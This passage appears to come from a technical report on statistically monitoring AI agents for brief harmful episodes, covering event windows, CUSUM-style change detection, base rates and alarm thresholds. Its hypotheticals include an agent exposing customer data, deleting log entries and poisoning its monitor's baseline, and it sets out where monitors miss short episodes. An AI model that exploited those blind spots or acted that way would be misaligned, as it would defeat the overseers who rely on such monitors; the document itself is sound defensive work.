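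Opposite effects can also cancel across events. In the earnings example, MacKinlay sorts the announcements by whether the news was good, bad or neutral. On announcement day, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for good news and −0.68% for bad. The average over all 600 announcements would be about 0.01%, so investors would wrongly appear to have ignored the news. Similarly, an average over many runs could hide a problem if some agents added permissions while others removed them.

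### How long the window should be

A window much longer than the episode adds noise without adding evidence. Suppose activity is above normal by δ for m observations, all of which fall inside a window of W observations. The expected test statistic is then

z = mδ / (σ√W)

For the outgoing data, δ is 2 megabytes, σ is 1 and m is four minutes. A window that is too short also weakens the result because it leaves out part of the episode.

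| Length of window | Minutes of the episode included | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 4.0 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| 60 minutes | 4 | 1.0 |
| 100 minutes | 4 | 0.8 |

With a 100-minute window, the investigator would need to average 25 independent episodes to expect a z of 4, the same as a four-minute window gives with one episode. A company that keeps only hourly totals has the same problem because it cannot choose a window shorter than an hour.

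Finance researchers face the same loss of statistical power. Kothari and Warner calculate that if shares gain an abnormal 10% on a single known day, a test on six average companies will detect it almost every time. If the same gain is spread over six months, a test on 200 companies will detect it only 65% of the time.

The shortest possible window is not always best, because the time of an event may be uncertain. In MacKinlay's example, some of the effect appeared the day after the announcement, probably because some companies published their earnings after the market had closed. He notes that researchers usually handle this with a two-day window, which loses little power. If two clocks in an agent's records may differ by a minute, adding a minute at each end of the window also loses little power. For a four-minute episode, this lowers the expected z from 4 to 3.3.

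A window that covers only the harm may exclude its cause and the clean-up. If the investigator looks only at 14:00 to 14:04, she will miss the failed test at 13:58 that led the agent to open the folder. She will also miss the agent deleting log entries at 14:10 or opening the folder again at 14:20.

A short window therefore suits the statistical test, and a longer one suits reading the trace. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) similarly uses one window of online service logs to detect a problem and another to look for the events that caused it. The cause may also have occurred hours earlier, in which case a window of a fixed number of minutes is of little use. *AgentTracer* (2026), a method for tracing attacks on agents, searches the logs for actions that match the suspicious operation and its target, then works backwards. In the folder example, this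 would mean looking for every earlier action that involved the folder, however long ago.

### When the event time comes from searching the data

The calculations so far assume that the investigator knew the time of the event before looking at the series she tests. An entry in the effect log can provide that time. If it shows that the folder became public at 14:00, she can run a single test on the outgoing data from 14:00 to 14:04.

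If she has no such entry, she might search the day for the four minutes with the most outgoing data. The usual 5% threshold of 1.64 no longer works, because the busiest four minutes of any day will look unusual. A day contains 1,437 four-minute windows that start on the minute, and about 72 of them should exceed the threshold even if nothing is wrong.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted false alarm probability by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during the day at or below 5% requires a threshold of 0.05/1,437, or about 0.000035, for each window. This corresponds to a z of about 3.98, so the example, with a z of 4, just passes. If the investigator also searched the permissions, file changes and error rate, there would be 5,748 tests and the example would fail.

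Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary here, because overlapping windows share most of their data. A scan statistic deals with this by treating the whole search as one test. The investigator calculates z for every window and keeps the highest value:

S = the largest z among all the windows searched

The analyst then runs the same search, with the same series and window lengths, on days known to be harmless and counts how often their highest value is at least as large. Suppose six of 199 comparable harmless days reach the value found on the suspicious day. Counting the suspicious day itself, the estimated probability that a harmless day would reach that value is (6 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 3.5%.

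Comparing the suspicious day with other whole days does not require activity to follow a normal distribution, and it preserves the natural bursts within each day. Shuffling individual minutes would break up those bursts and make an ordinary busy period look rare. But a company that has just changed its model may have few comparable days. With only 19, the lowest probability the method can give is 1/20, or 5%, no matter how extreme the suspicious day is. Tests that run continuously as data arrive need a different correction.

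Searching for the window also makes an episode look larger than it was, because the search is likely to pick a window in which random variation raised the total. A second source, such as the access log, can provide a fairer estimate if the investigator did not use it to choose the window. She should also record how she found the event time and how many alternatives she tried, since readers need this to judge the result. For the same reason, if a company chose the period for an outside investigator to review, the report should explain how.

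Event windows can overlap when episodes are close together. If the agent opens the folder at 14:00 and again at 14:20, a half-hour window contains both, so counting each as a separate event would use some of the same data twice. The investigator can shorten the windows or treat the two openings as one group.

Episodes in different runs may also share a cause. If a storage fault makes ten agents troubleshoot at the same time, treating their records as independent makes the standard error too small. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two runs, the true standard error of the average is √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, times the one calculated for independent runs, so an apparent z of 4 is really about 2.1.

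Finally, the baseline may contain an earlier, unnoticed episode. Suppose the machine sent 5 megabytes a minute more than normal for 10 of the 100 baseline minutes. This raises the baseline average by 0.5 megabytes and the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.8, so the z for the new episode falls from 4 to about 1.7. An agent that often sends data where it should not could therefore make its own behaviour look normal.

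Using the median instead of the average reduces this problem, since those ten minutes would raise the median by only about 0.14 megabytes. The investigator should also use a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme values than the standard deviation is. Removing known episodes from the baseline helps too, but she should set the removal rule beforehand. If she removes every busy minute, the baseline will be too quiet and ordinary work will look suspicious.

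## Statistical tests for changes that appear and then vanish

A monitor that follows an agent at work must decide after every step whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. An investigator working afterward can examine the whole day's record before deciding which few minutes were unusual.

Suppose a monitor scores how suspicious each of an agent's steps looks. The scores follow one distribution while the agent works normally, switch to another at an unknown step when the harm begins, and switch back when the agent undoes the harm. Statistical tests are useful when the evidence at each step is weak but adds up over several steps.

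### Why the shortest average delay is the wrong aim

Most research on change detection concerns changes that last, such as a machine slipping out of adjustment. The usual aim is to minimize the average delay between the change and the alarm for a given rate of false alarms.

Minimising the average delay can favour the worse test when an episode is transient. Suppose test A always raises an alarm five steps after onset, while test B raises one after two steps half the time and after 20 steps otherwise. The average delay is five steps for A and 11 for B. But if the episode ends after three steps, A is always too late, while B is in time for half of the episodes. A better aim is to maximise the probability of an alarm within a set window after onset, and to count any later alarm as a miss.

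Whether a late alarm counts as a miss depends on what the alarm is for. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2023) notes that air pollution can be worth detecting after it has ended, so average delay may be a reasonable measure there. An alarm about an attack is useless once the attack has succeeded. A late alarm about the public folder would not prevent the exposure but could still be useful, so a company could run one test to interrupt agents and another to find episodes for review.

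The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing is wrong. If a company's agents take 50,000 harmless steps a day, an average run length of 10,000 means about five false alarms a day.

A test can have a long average run length and still be very likely to raise a false alarm in some periods. For example, a test that raises no alarms for 10,000 steps and then raises one at almost every step has an average run length of just over 10,000. Sokolov and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m observations, given no earlier false alarm. Keeping this probability at or below α also guarantees an average run length of at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α.

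The two measures agree when false alarms are equally likely at every step. The probability of a false alarm in m observations is then

1 − (1 − 1/ARL)^m

where ARL is the average run length. With an average run length of 10,000, a harmless run of 60 steps has a 0.6% chance of a false alarm. The tests that Sokolov and colleagues simulated came close to this formula, but their simulated observations were independent of each other.

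### Turning a score into evidence

The tests use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is during an episode with how probable it is during normal work:

ℓ = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

Here x is the score, f₁ is its probability density during an episode and f₀ is its density during normal work. A ratio of 10 means the score is ten times as likely during an episode as during normal work. If the scores are independent, the ratios for several steps multiply, so their logarithms add. The log-likelihood ratio, λ = log ℓ (using natural logarithms), is positive when the score is more likely during an episode and negative when it is more likely during normal work.

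Suppose scores have a mean of 0 during normal work and 2 during an episode, with a variance of 1 in both cases and a normal distribution. The formula then simplifies to

λ = 2x − 2

A score of 1 is halfway between the two means and counts for neither side.

### Five tests on one series

In a hypothetical run, the monitor scores six steps at 0.1, −0.4, 2.3, 1.9, 2.2 and −0.2. The folder is public during the third to fifth steps.

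The Shewhart test uses only the latest observation and raises an alarm if that observation's log ratio reaches a threshold. It suits episodes that last a single step or contain an observation that is strong evidence by itself.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the log ratios but returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

V(t) = max(0, V(t − 1) + λ(t))

It therefore uses all the evidence since the total last stood at zero. This suits changes that last, or whose length is completely unknown.

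Window-limited CUSUM takes the largest sum of log ratios over all runs of up to M consecutive observations ending at the current step. It suits episodes with a known maximum length.

The finite moving average adds up the last L log ratios. This works best if every episode lasts L steps. If an episode is shorter, some of the L values come from normal work and lower the sum.

The truncated Shiryaev–Roberts test adds up likelihood ratios rather than their logarithms. With a window of three observations, its statistic is

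W(t) = ℓ(t) + ℓ(t)ℓ(t − 1) + ℓ(t)ℓ(t − 1)ℓ(t − 2)

Each term is the evidence for one possible onset: this step, the previous step or the one before that. The test suits cases where an alarm must come within a fixed number of steps after onset. An alarm now would be in time for any of the three onsets, so the test adds up the evidence for all three. Window-limited CUSUM uses only the evidence for the most likely onset.

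The table shows each statistic for the six steps, with a window of three observations for the last three tests.

| Step | Score | Log ratio (Shewhart) | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving sum | Truncated Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −2.8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | −2.0 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 92.5 |
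| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 976 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −2.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

With a threshold of 6, CUSUM raises an alarm only at the fifth step, just before the agent closes the folder. A CUSUM threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least e^b, about 403 here. The truncated Shiryaev–Roberts test has the same guarantee if its threshold is 403, and it also raises an alarm at the fifth step. A Shewhart test with this average run length needs a single score of about 2.81 to raise an alarm, so it misses the episode.

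At the sixth step, CUSUM is still at 4.4 because it has a long memory, so a harmless score of 1.8 at the seventh step would set off an alarm after the folder was private again. The windowed statistics have already fallen much further by the sixth step.

If the agent had closed the folder one step earlier and the fifth score had been ordinary, none of the tests would have raised an alarm.

### Which test is proved to be best

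Which test is best depends on how one defines "best". For a lasting change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay among all tests with the same average run length. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) describes this result as exact, but it requires full knowledge of the distributions before and after the change.

The most relevant result for short episodes comes from Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*. They count an alarm as a success only if it comes within the first ξ observations after onset, and they treat all alarms inside this window equally.

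Their main criterion is an average. Imagine a test that runs on harmless data and restarts after each false alarm. Pick one of its active steps at random and let an episode begin there. The criterion is the probability that the test raises an alarm within ξ observations. Tajer and Heydari prove that this probability equals

E[W at the alarm] / ARL

where both quantities describe how the test behaves on harmless data. For a fixed average run length, the best test is therefore the one whose statistic W is highest, on average, when it raises an alarm.

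A version of the truncated Shiryaev–Roberts test is provably exactly optimal by this criterion. Its threshold varies with the most recent likelihood ratios, because strong evidence at this step will still count at the next one, which can make it worth waiting. With a window of two observations, the stronger the evidence at the previous step, the less the test needs at this one.

The proof does not cover the worst case, in which the episode begins when the test is least likely to catch it. If an alarm counts only on the episode's first observation, the Shewhart test is exactly optimal both on average and in the worst case. For longer windows, Tajer and Heydari prove only that the worst-case probability of detection cannot exceed the average. Their earlier conference paper claimed exact worst-case optimality for longer windows too.

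They also give a worst-case result for a constant threshold, but it is asymptotic: the probability of success approaches 1 as the average run length and the window both grow without limit, provided that the window grows fast enough. We can therefore conclude little from it about a window of two or three steps.

In their simulations, the advantage of the optimal test depended on the kind of change. For a mean shift of 1, a window of two observations and an average run length near 100, the optimal test succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for Shewhart and 9.9% for CUSUM. These figures are for the least favourable of five onset times. With an average run length near 20, the three tests were almost equal, at 45.5%, 45.2% and 43.2% respectively.

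The optimal test's advantage over the CUSUM was much larger when the mean stayed the same and the standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.2. No single score could then have a likelihood ratio above 5, so a CUSUM that stood at zero could reach at most 2 log 5, or about 3.2, within two observations. At long run lengths its threshold was higher than that, so it almost never succeeded at the least favourable onset time, while the optimal test still had a substantial chance.

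The varying threshold helps less at long run lengths. In another simulation, with a window of three, it raised the success rate from 82.6% to 88.8% at an average run length near 50, but the gain was small near 200. Calculating the threshold in advance also takes a lot of computation. With 100 possible values for each past likelihood ratio, the table has 100 entries for a window of two, 10,000 for a window of three and 10 billion for a window of six. A company that wants few false alarms would probably lose little by using a constant threshold.

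### How much evidence fits into a short episode

The choice of test often matters less than how much evidence each observation provides. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this as the average log-likelihood ratio during an episode:

D = the mean of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) when x comes from f₁

In the example, λ is 2x − 2 and the mean score during an episode is 2, so D is 2. More generally, when the variance is 1, shifting the mean by μ gives D = μ²/2.

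Tajer and Heydari use D to define a scale for the length of the window:

log(ARL) / D

For an average run length of 10,000, the natural log is about 9.2. With a divergence of 2, the scale is 9.2/2, or about 4.6 observations. Roughly, an alarm requires 9.2 units of evidence, and each abnormal observation provides two. The same formula approximates the average delay of CUSUM for a lasting change.

A two-step episode provides four units on average, less than half of what the test needs. This is a problem for agents because their median recovery from ordinary desktop errors took two steps.

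The scale is a guide rather than a strict limit. Tajer and Heydari prove that a window longer than the scale is sufficient when the run length is large, but they do not prove that a test must fail in a shorter window. Some short episodes produce unusually high scores. For a test that adds up the last two scores, the table shows how often the sum passes the threshold at the second step of a two-step episode, when the threshold guarantees at least the stated average run length.

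| Shift in mean | Divergence | Average run length | Scale, in observations | Two-step episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 19% |
| 4 | 8 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 97% |

The company can catch more short episodes by accepting a hundred times as many false alarms, or by finding a score that separates harmful steps from harmless ones more clearly. A better score is by far the more effective choice if the company can find one, because doubling the shift in the score quadruples the divergence.

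The same reasoning works for a monitor that either flags a step or doesn't. Suppose it flags 30% of harmful steps and 1% of harmless ones. A flagged step has a likelihood ratio of 30, which is a log ratio of about 3.4, and an unflagged step has a log ratio of about −0.35. The divergence is 0.3 × 3.4 − 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.78, and the scale for an average run length of 10,000 is about 12 steps. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful steps and 0.1% of harmless ones has a divergence of about 5.9 and a scale of about 1.6 steps.

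With the weaker monitor, a company could wait for two flags in a row before raising an alarm. If the steps are independent, the average run length is about 10,100 steps, but the company catches only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of two-step episodes.

The scale is the number of observations, not steps or minutes. If a company records outgoing data every second, a four-minute exposure contains 240 observations even if the agent takes only two steps. However, readings from neighbouring seconds tend to be similar, so these 240 observations provide less evidence than 240 independent ones would.

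### When nobody knows how long an episode will last

A company rarely knows in advance how long an agent will take to undo its action. Sokolov and colleagues show that three of the tests all come from finding the most likely episode given the data. The result is CUSUM if nothing is known about the episode's length, window-limited CUSUM if its maximum length is known, and the finite moving average if its exact length is known.

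The comparison used a shift in mean of 1. Episodes lasted 5 to 10 observations in one set of simulations and 7 to 15 in another, with every length weighted equally. The comparison also included a modified moving average that can raise an alarm before its window is full, using adjusted thresholds for the first few observations. The table shows the probability of an alarm before the episode ended, for the least favourable onset time.

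| Length of episode | Chance of a false alarm | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving average | Modified moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 10% in any 10 observations | 74.2% | 74.4% | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| 5–10 | 0.1% in any 10 observations | 12.9% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| 7–15 | 10% in any 15 observations | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| 7–15 | 0.1% in any 15 observations | 31.7% | 32.5% | 28.2% | 29.6% |

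The choice of test matters much less than the false alarm limit. The modified moving average did best when false alarms were common, and window-limited CUSUM did best when they were rare. Sokolov and colleagues recommend setting the window to the length of the longest expected episode for window-limited CUSUM and the shortest for the moving average.

The modification could be useful for monitoring agents, because a run may be short and the harm may come in its first few steps. But the shortest episodes in these simulations lasted five observations, and shorter ones would be harder to detect.

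Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, studied episodes that are equally likely to end at every step, however long they have lasted. They proved that CUSUM with a small deduction at each observation has the best worst-case performance for these episodes. If episodes last five observations on average, the deduction is 0.22.

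The deduction made little difference. With a shift of 2 and at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 observations, the modified CUSUM caught 37.5% of episodes and the ordinary CUSUM caught 37.0%. The rates were low partly because 36% of such episodes last only one or two observations. When every episode lasted five observations, the modified CUSUM caught 67% and the moving average caught 75%. The average duration of episodes is therefore a poor predictor of how many a test will catch.

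Another advantage of the moving average is that it doesn't require a guess about the size of the shift. When scores follow a normal distribution, it just adds them up. Tartakovsky and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess, using episodes that lasted ten observations on average. When they assumed a shift of 2 but the true shift was 1, the modified CUSUM caught 17% of episodes and the moving average caught 25%. When the true shift was 2, as assumed, the modified CUSUM caught 61% and the moving average 52%. A company that has seen few harmful episodes has little basis for guessing the size of the shift, which favours the moving average.

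### Whether agents fit the assumptions

None of these four papers tests its methods on AI agents. Tartakovsky and colleagues applied theirs to faint streaks left by satellites in telescope images, and the others used only simulated data or mathematics. The main proofs assume that observations are independent, and most also assume that the distributions before and during the change are known. Data from agents is unlikely to satisfy either assumption fully.

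A company can estimate the normal distribution of scores from harmless runs, but a long average run length depends on rare, high scores. Suppose it assumes a standard deviation of 1 and sets a Shewhart threshold for an average run length of 10,000. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the average run length is only about 1,000. Checking the threshold directly would take about 100,000 harmless steps to produce even ten false alarms at the intended rate.

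The distribution during an episode is harder to estimate, because confirmed episodes are rare and the next one may look different. Synthetic attacks provide more examples, but only of harms that somebody has thought of. A test can instead consider every possible size and start time of the change and use the combination that fits the data best. Computation then grows with each new observation unless the test searches only a recent window.

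Xie and colleagues propose a method that takes at least ten times less computation than the windowed search. It estimates the size of the change from the most recent observations and uses that estimate in CUSUM. For lasting changes, its detection delay approaches the shortest possible as the average run length grows. They call it window-limited CUSUM, but it is a different test from the one of the same name that Sokolov and colleagues studied.

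This method does little to help detect a two-step episode, because its estimate comes entirely from normal scores at the first abnormal step and includes only one abnormal score at the second. A company could instead run several tests at once, each assuming a different shift. To keep the overall false alarm rate about the same with ten tests, it would need to raise each CUSUM threshold by roughly log 10, or 2.3. With a divergence of 2, detection would then take about one more abnormal observation, which a short episode may not provide.

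Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because an agent that is troubleshooting may take several suspicious-looking but harmless steps in a row. The monitor in the earlier example flags 1% of harmless steps and raises an alarm after two consecutive flags. If each flag on a harmless step is followed by another half the time, the average run length falls from about 10,100 steps to about 400, even though the monitor still flags only 1% of harmless steps.

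In principle, a test can allow for this by judging each score in light of the steps before it. The first flag after a quiet period would then count for more than a flag that follows another. However, the company would need enough data to estimate how each score depends on earlier steps, and Tajer and Heydari note that their results would need changes to apply to this case.

A simpler remedy, also used when searching a finished record, is to set the threshold using complete harmless runs, which preserve natural bursts of activity. This measures false alarms per run, which may be more useful than the average run length when most runs are short. However, the proof of optimality no longer applies, and the company needs a large, varied set of runs that it is confident are harmless.

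The distribution of harmless scores may also change when a company updates its model. A score that worked well on one Claude model missed most of the lasting errors made by a later one. Suppose the new version's harmless scores have a mean of 0.5 instead of 0. The Shewhart test's average run length then falls from 10,000 to about 1,600. CUSUM is affected more because it adds the error to its total at every step. Its average log ratio on harmless steps rises from −2 to −1, and a threshold of 9.2 guarantees an average run length of only 100 instead of 10,000.

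The company can estimate the distribution again for each version. At 50,000 steps a day, collecting 100,000 harmless steps takes two days, during which the company has no reliable threshold. It can avoid most of this gap by running the new version on a stored set of tasks before release, if those tasks resemble real ones. Either way, someone has to check that the new steps are harmless.

A new version's scores usually stay different until the next update, and ordinary CUSUM was designed to detect this kind of lasting change. A company could run CUSUM on daily average scores to find out when its baseline is out of date, and run a short-window test on individual steps to look for episodes.

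## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms against missed incidents

Most monitors score each run or step, and the company has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more of the harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. The right threshold depends mainly on how rare harm is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### One threshold, two error rates

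Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor scores each run. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless runs and 3 for harmful ones.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 98 | 158,600 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 84 | 22,700 | 0.4% |
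| 3 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 50 | 1,350 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 0.003% | 16 | 32 | 33% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A monitor that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, and a good one produces a curve that rises steeply near the left edge. Xu and colleagues used the area under this curve (AUC) to measure their judges and probe. The monitor in the table has an AUC of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

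A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall. The same monitor looks much worse on this curve, because its precision is below 1% at every threshold where it catches at least 80% of the harmful runs.

The two curves differ because the ROC curve does not depend on how many runs are harmless. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases, in which a classifier detects 60% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 40% of the negative ones. Its precision is 60% when ten cases are positive but 33% when only five are, although its point on the ROC curve is the same. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.01% for the million runs.

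A high AUC from a test in which a third of the runs are harmful is weak evidence of how many alarms will be real in ordinary use. To estimate that, the company needs to know the false alarm rate at its planned threshold and roughly how rare harm is.

A small change in the threshold can have a large effect on how often a system acts. Automoderator is software that undoes Wikipedia edits when a model gives them a high risk score. Wikimedia's *How many edits would Automoderator revert per day at different caution levels?* (2023) applied several thresholds to a year of edits. On the English Wikipedia, the software would have undone 46 edits a day at a threshold of 0.99 and 308 a day at 0.97.

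### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Now suppose the company has a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Among the same million runs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 runs. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

so about 1 alarm in 112 is real. People often expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful.

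Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful runs would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would leave 100 false alarms and raise precision to 47%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a small site whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which are affected by two intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% if the detection rate is perfect and 58% if it is 70%. With 100 false alarms a day, precision falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches both intrusions.

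The base rate also depends on what the monitor scores. If each of the million runs has 60 steps and each harmful run contains a two-step episode, only 200 of 60 million steps are harmful, or 1 in 300,000. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps would produce about 600,000 false flags. This is a particular problem for short episodes, because a monitor that scores single steps can react to them soonest but has the lowest base rate.

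### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

If missing an incident would do enough harm, a company should accept many false alarms to avoid it. A threshold with low precision can therefore be the right one.

Let π be the share of runs that are harmful, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, meaning what the company loses by missing an episode that it would have avoided by catching it. The monitor gives a run the score x, and f₁(x) and f₀(x) are again the probability densities of that score for harmful and harmless runs. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the run is harmful are

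πf₁(x) / ((1 − π)f₀(x))

If p is the probability of harm, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F and staying silent has an expected cost of pC_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pC_M is larger than (1 − p)C_F, or in other words when the odds of harm exceed C_F/C_M. Rearranging gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio:

f₁(x)/f₀(x) > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_F/C_M)

If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. The company should then raise an alarm whenever the probability that a run is harmful, given the evidence, is above about 1 in 1,000.

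The monitor with a precision of 0.9% easily passes this test. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. If each false alarm is a loss of one unit, the company loses 9,999 units to false alarms and avoids 90 misses that would have lost it a total of 90,000 units.

For the monitor with normally distributed scores, a likelihood ratio of 10 corresponds to a score of about 2.27. At that threshold, the monitor catches 77% of harmful runs and raises about 11,700 false alarms.

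The result is only as good as the estimates of π and the two costs, and companies rarely know any of them well. An error in any of the three matters equally. The threshold should be ten times higher if harm is ten times rarer than the company thinks, or if the cost of a miss is a tenth of its estimate. Trying several plausible values represents this uncertainty better than calculating one threshold to three decimal places.

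### How duration and residual harm change the cost

The loss from a missed incident is the damage that a response could have prevented or reduced, plus whatever the company would have gained by knowing about the incident. It excludes damage that was complete before an alarm would have sounded, because an alarm can't undo that damage.

For an exposed folder, let d be how long the folder would stay open without an alarm, t the time from onset to response and h the cost of each minute of exposure. If R is the value of following up afterwards, for instance by warning customers whose invoices someone downloaded, then

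C_M = h × max(0, d − t) + R

Suppose h is 100 units and R is 500, where one unit is the cost of a false alarm. With 1 harmful run in 10,000, the threshold varies widely:

| Folder stays open for | Response after | Cost of a miss | Threshold for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 800 | 12.5 |
| 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 500 | 20 |
| 10 hours | 30 minutes | 57,500 | 0.17 |

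A threshold below 1 means raising an alarm even when the score slightly favours the view that nothing is wrong.

At 14:00, nobody knows how long the folder will stay open, so a live monitor's threshold has to be based on the average cost of a miss. In an earlier example, agents closed 90% of folders after four minutes and left the rest open for ten hours. If the response comes after one minute, the average cost of a miss is 6,760 units, which gives a threshold of about 1.5.

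The value of following up, R, depends on how much harm remains after the agent corrects itself. If the access log shows that nobody opened the folder, then no customer needs a warning and R consists only of what the company learns about its agent. If someone copied the invoices, R may be much larger than the value of the minutes saved.

These calculations can lead a company to ignore brief exposures, because a late alarm prevents none of the harm. A company that wants to know whether its agents tend to open customer folders therefore has to include the value of that knowledge in R.

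### Waiting for several flags in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is a persistence filter, which raises an alarm only after several consecutive flags. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless steps independently, the chance that it flags three given steps in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. Requiring three consecutive flags instead of one reduces the chance of a false alarm in a harmless 60-step run from 45% to about 0.006%.

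The filter achieves this by ignoring everything short. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of harmful steps, again independently:

| Harmful steps in the episode | Caught with any one flag | Caught with two in a row | Caught with three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 22% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 39% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 70% |

A filter that needs three flags misses every episode of one or two steps, even if the monitor recognises every harmful step, except in the rare case where a false flag falls next to the episode. In ReInBench, the median recovery from desktop errors took two steps. If agents reverse harm as quickly, this filter would miss about half of those reversals, but nobody has measured how quick they are.

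The filter also delays the alarms it does raise. The third flag may come just as the agent is closing the folder. Like hourly snapshots, the filter makes long episodes look more common than they are.

The reduction in false alarms is also smaller when false flags cluster. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur 2,500 times as often as they would if the flags were independent.

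Waiting can still be reasonable when the suspect is likely to continue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that responding to every intrusion signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. Waiting will give the company more evidence about an intruder who stays in a system for days, but not about an agent that has already closed the folder.

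For some harms, one observation is enough to raise an alarm, as with the prohibitions that Bühler and colleagues check. A persistence filter suits weak evidence of harms that last.

### Keeping brief episodes without paging someone for each flag

The company can store every flag, which costs little, and alert a person about only some of them. An analyst can look through a week's flags for patterns, but that review doesn't shorten the exposures, so the company still needs a faster response to the most serious flags.

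Thresholds can also differ by action, with the same rule for weighing false alarms against missed incidents applied to each. A change to customer data permissions would need little evidence to trigger an alarm, while a mistyped search would need so much that it would almost never trigger one.

Narrowing the search this way also raises the base rate. Suppose 2,000 of the million runs change permissions on customer folders, and 50 of those are harmful. The monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would then raise 45 true alarms and about 20 false ones, a precision of about 70%. The real figure would probably be lower, because harmless permission changes resemble harmful ones more than ordinary runs do. Detecting the other 50 harmful runs, which don't change these permissions, would need a different rule.

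A monitor that looks for transient episodes by flagging every action an agent soon reverses would raise false alarms, because agents and other software often undo their own work for ordinary reasons, such as deleting a temporary file. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* describes AvicBot, a Wikipedia bot whose only reverted edits were ones it had reverted itself. The researchers concluded that the vast majority were routine, because the bot was constantly updating lists of categories. A reversal is more informative when it involves something sensitive, such as the permissions on customer data.

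Another option is to lower the threshold after a first flag. Suppose the company will wake an engineer only if the odds of harm are at least 1 to 10. If the odds start at about 1 to 10,000, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the first flag has a ratio of 30, further independent evidence needs a ratio of only about 33.

In a long episode, the monitor can get more evidence from the agent's next steps. A one-step episode has no later harmful step, so the monitor has to find more evidence about the same moment. If the agent appears to have made a folder public, for example, the monitor could check the effect log to see whether the folder did become public and whether it held customer data, or ask a second model to examine the steps just before the change.

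If the second check also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, it would reduce the 10,089 alarms to about 181, of which 81 would be real. Two models reading the same trace are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which is a reason to use the effect log for the second check.

### How many alarms people can review

If the million runs take 30 days, the monitor that raises 10,089 alarms produces 336 a day, of which three are real. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alarms, at five minutes each, can check 72, so the company needs five reviewers. Each would see a real incident about once every day and a half.

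If the company has only one reviewer, the threshold has to limit alarms to the 2,160 she can examine in the 30 days. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, that means a threshold of about 2.87, at which the monitor catches 55% of harmful runs. The lower threshold from the cost rule would have caught 77%.

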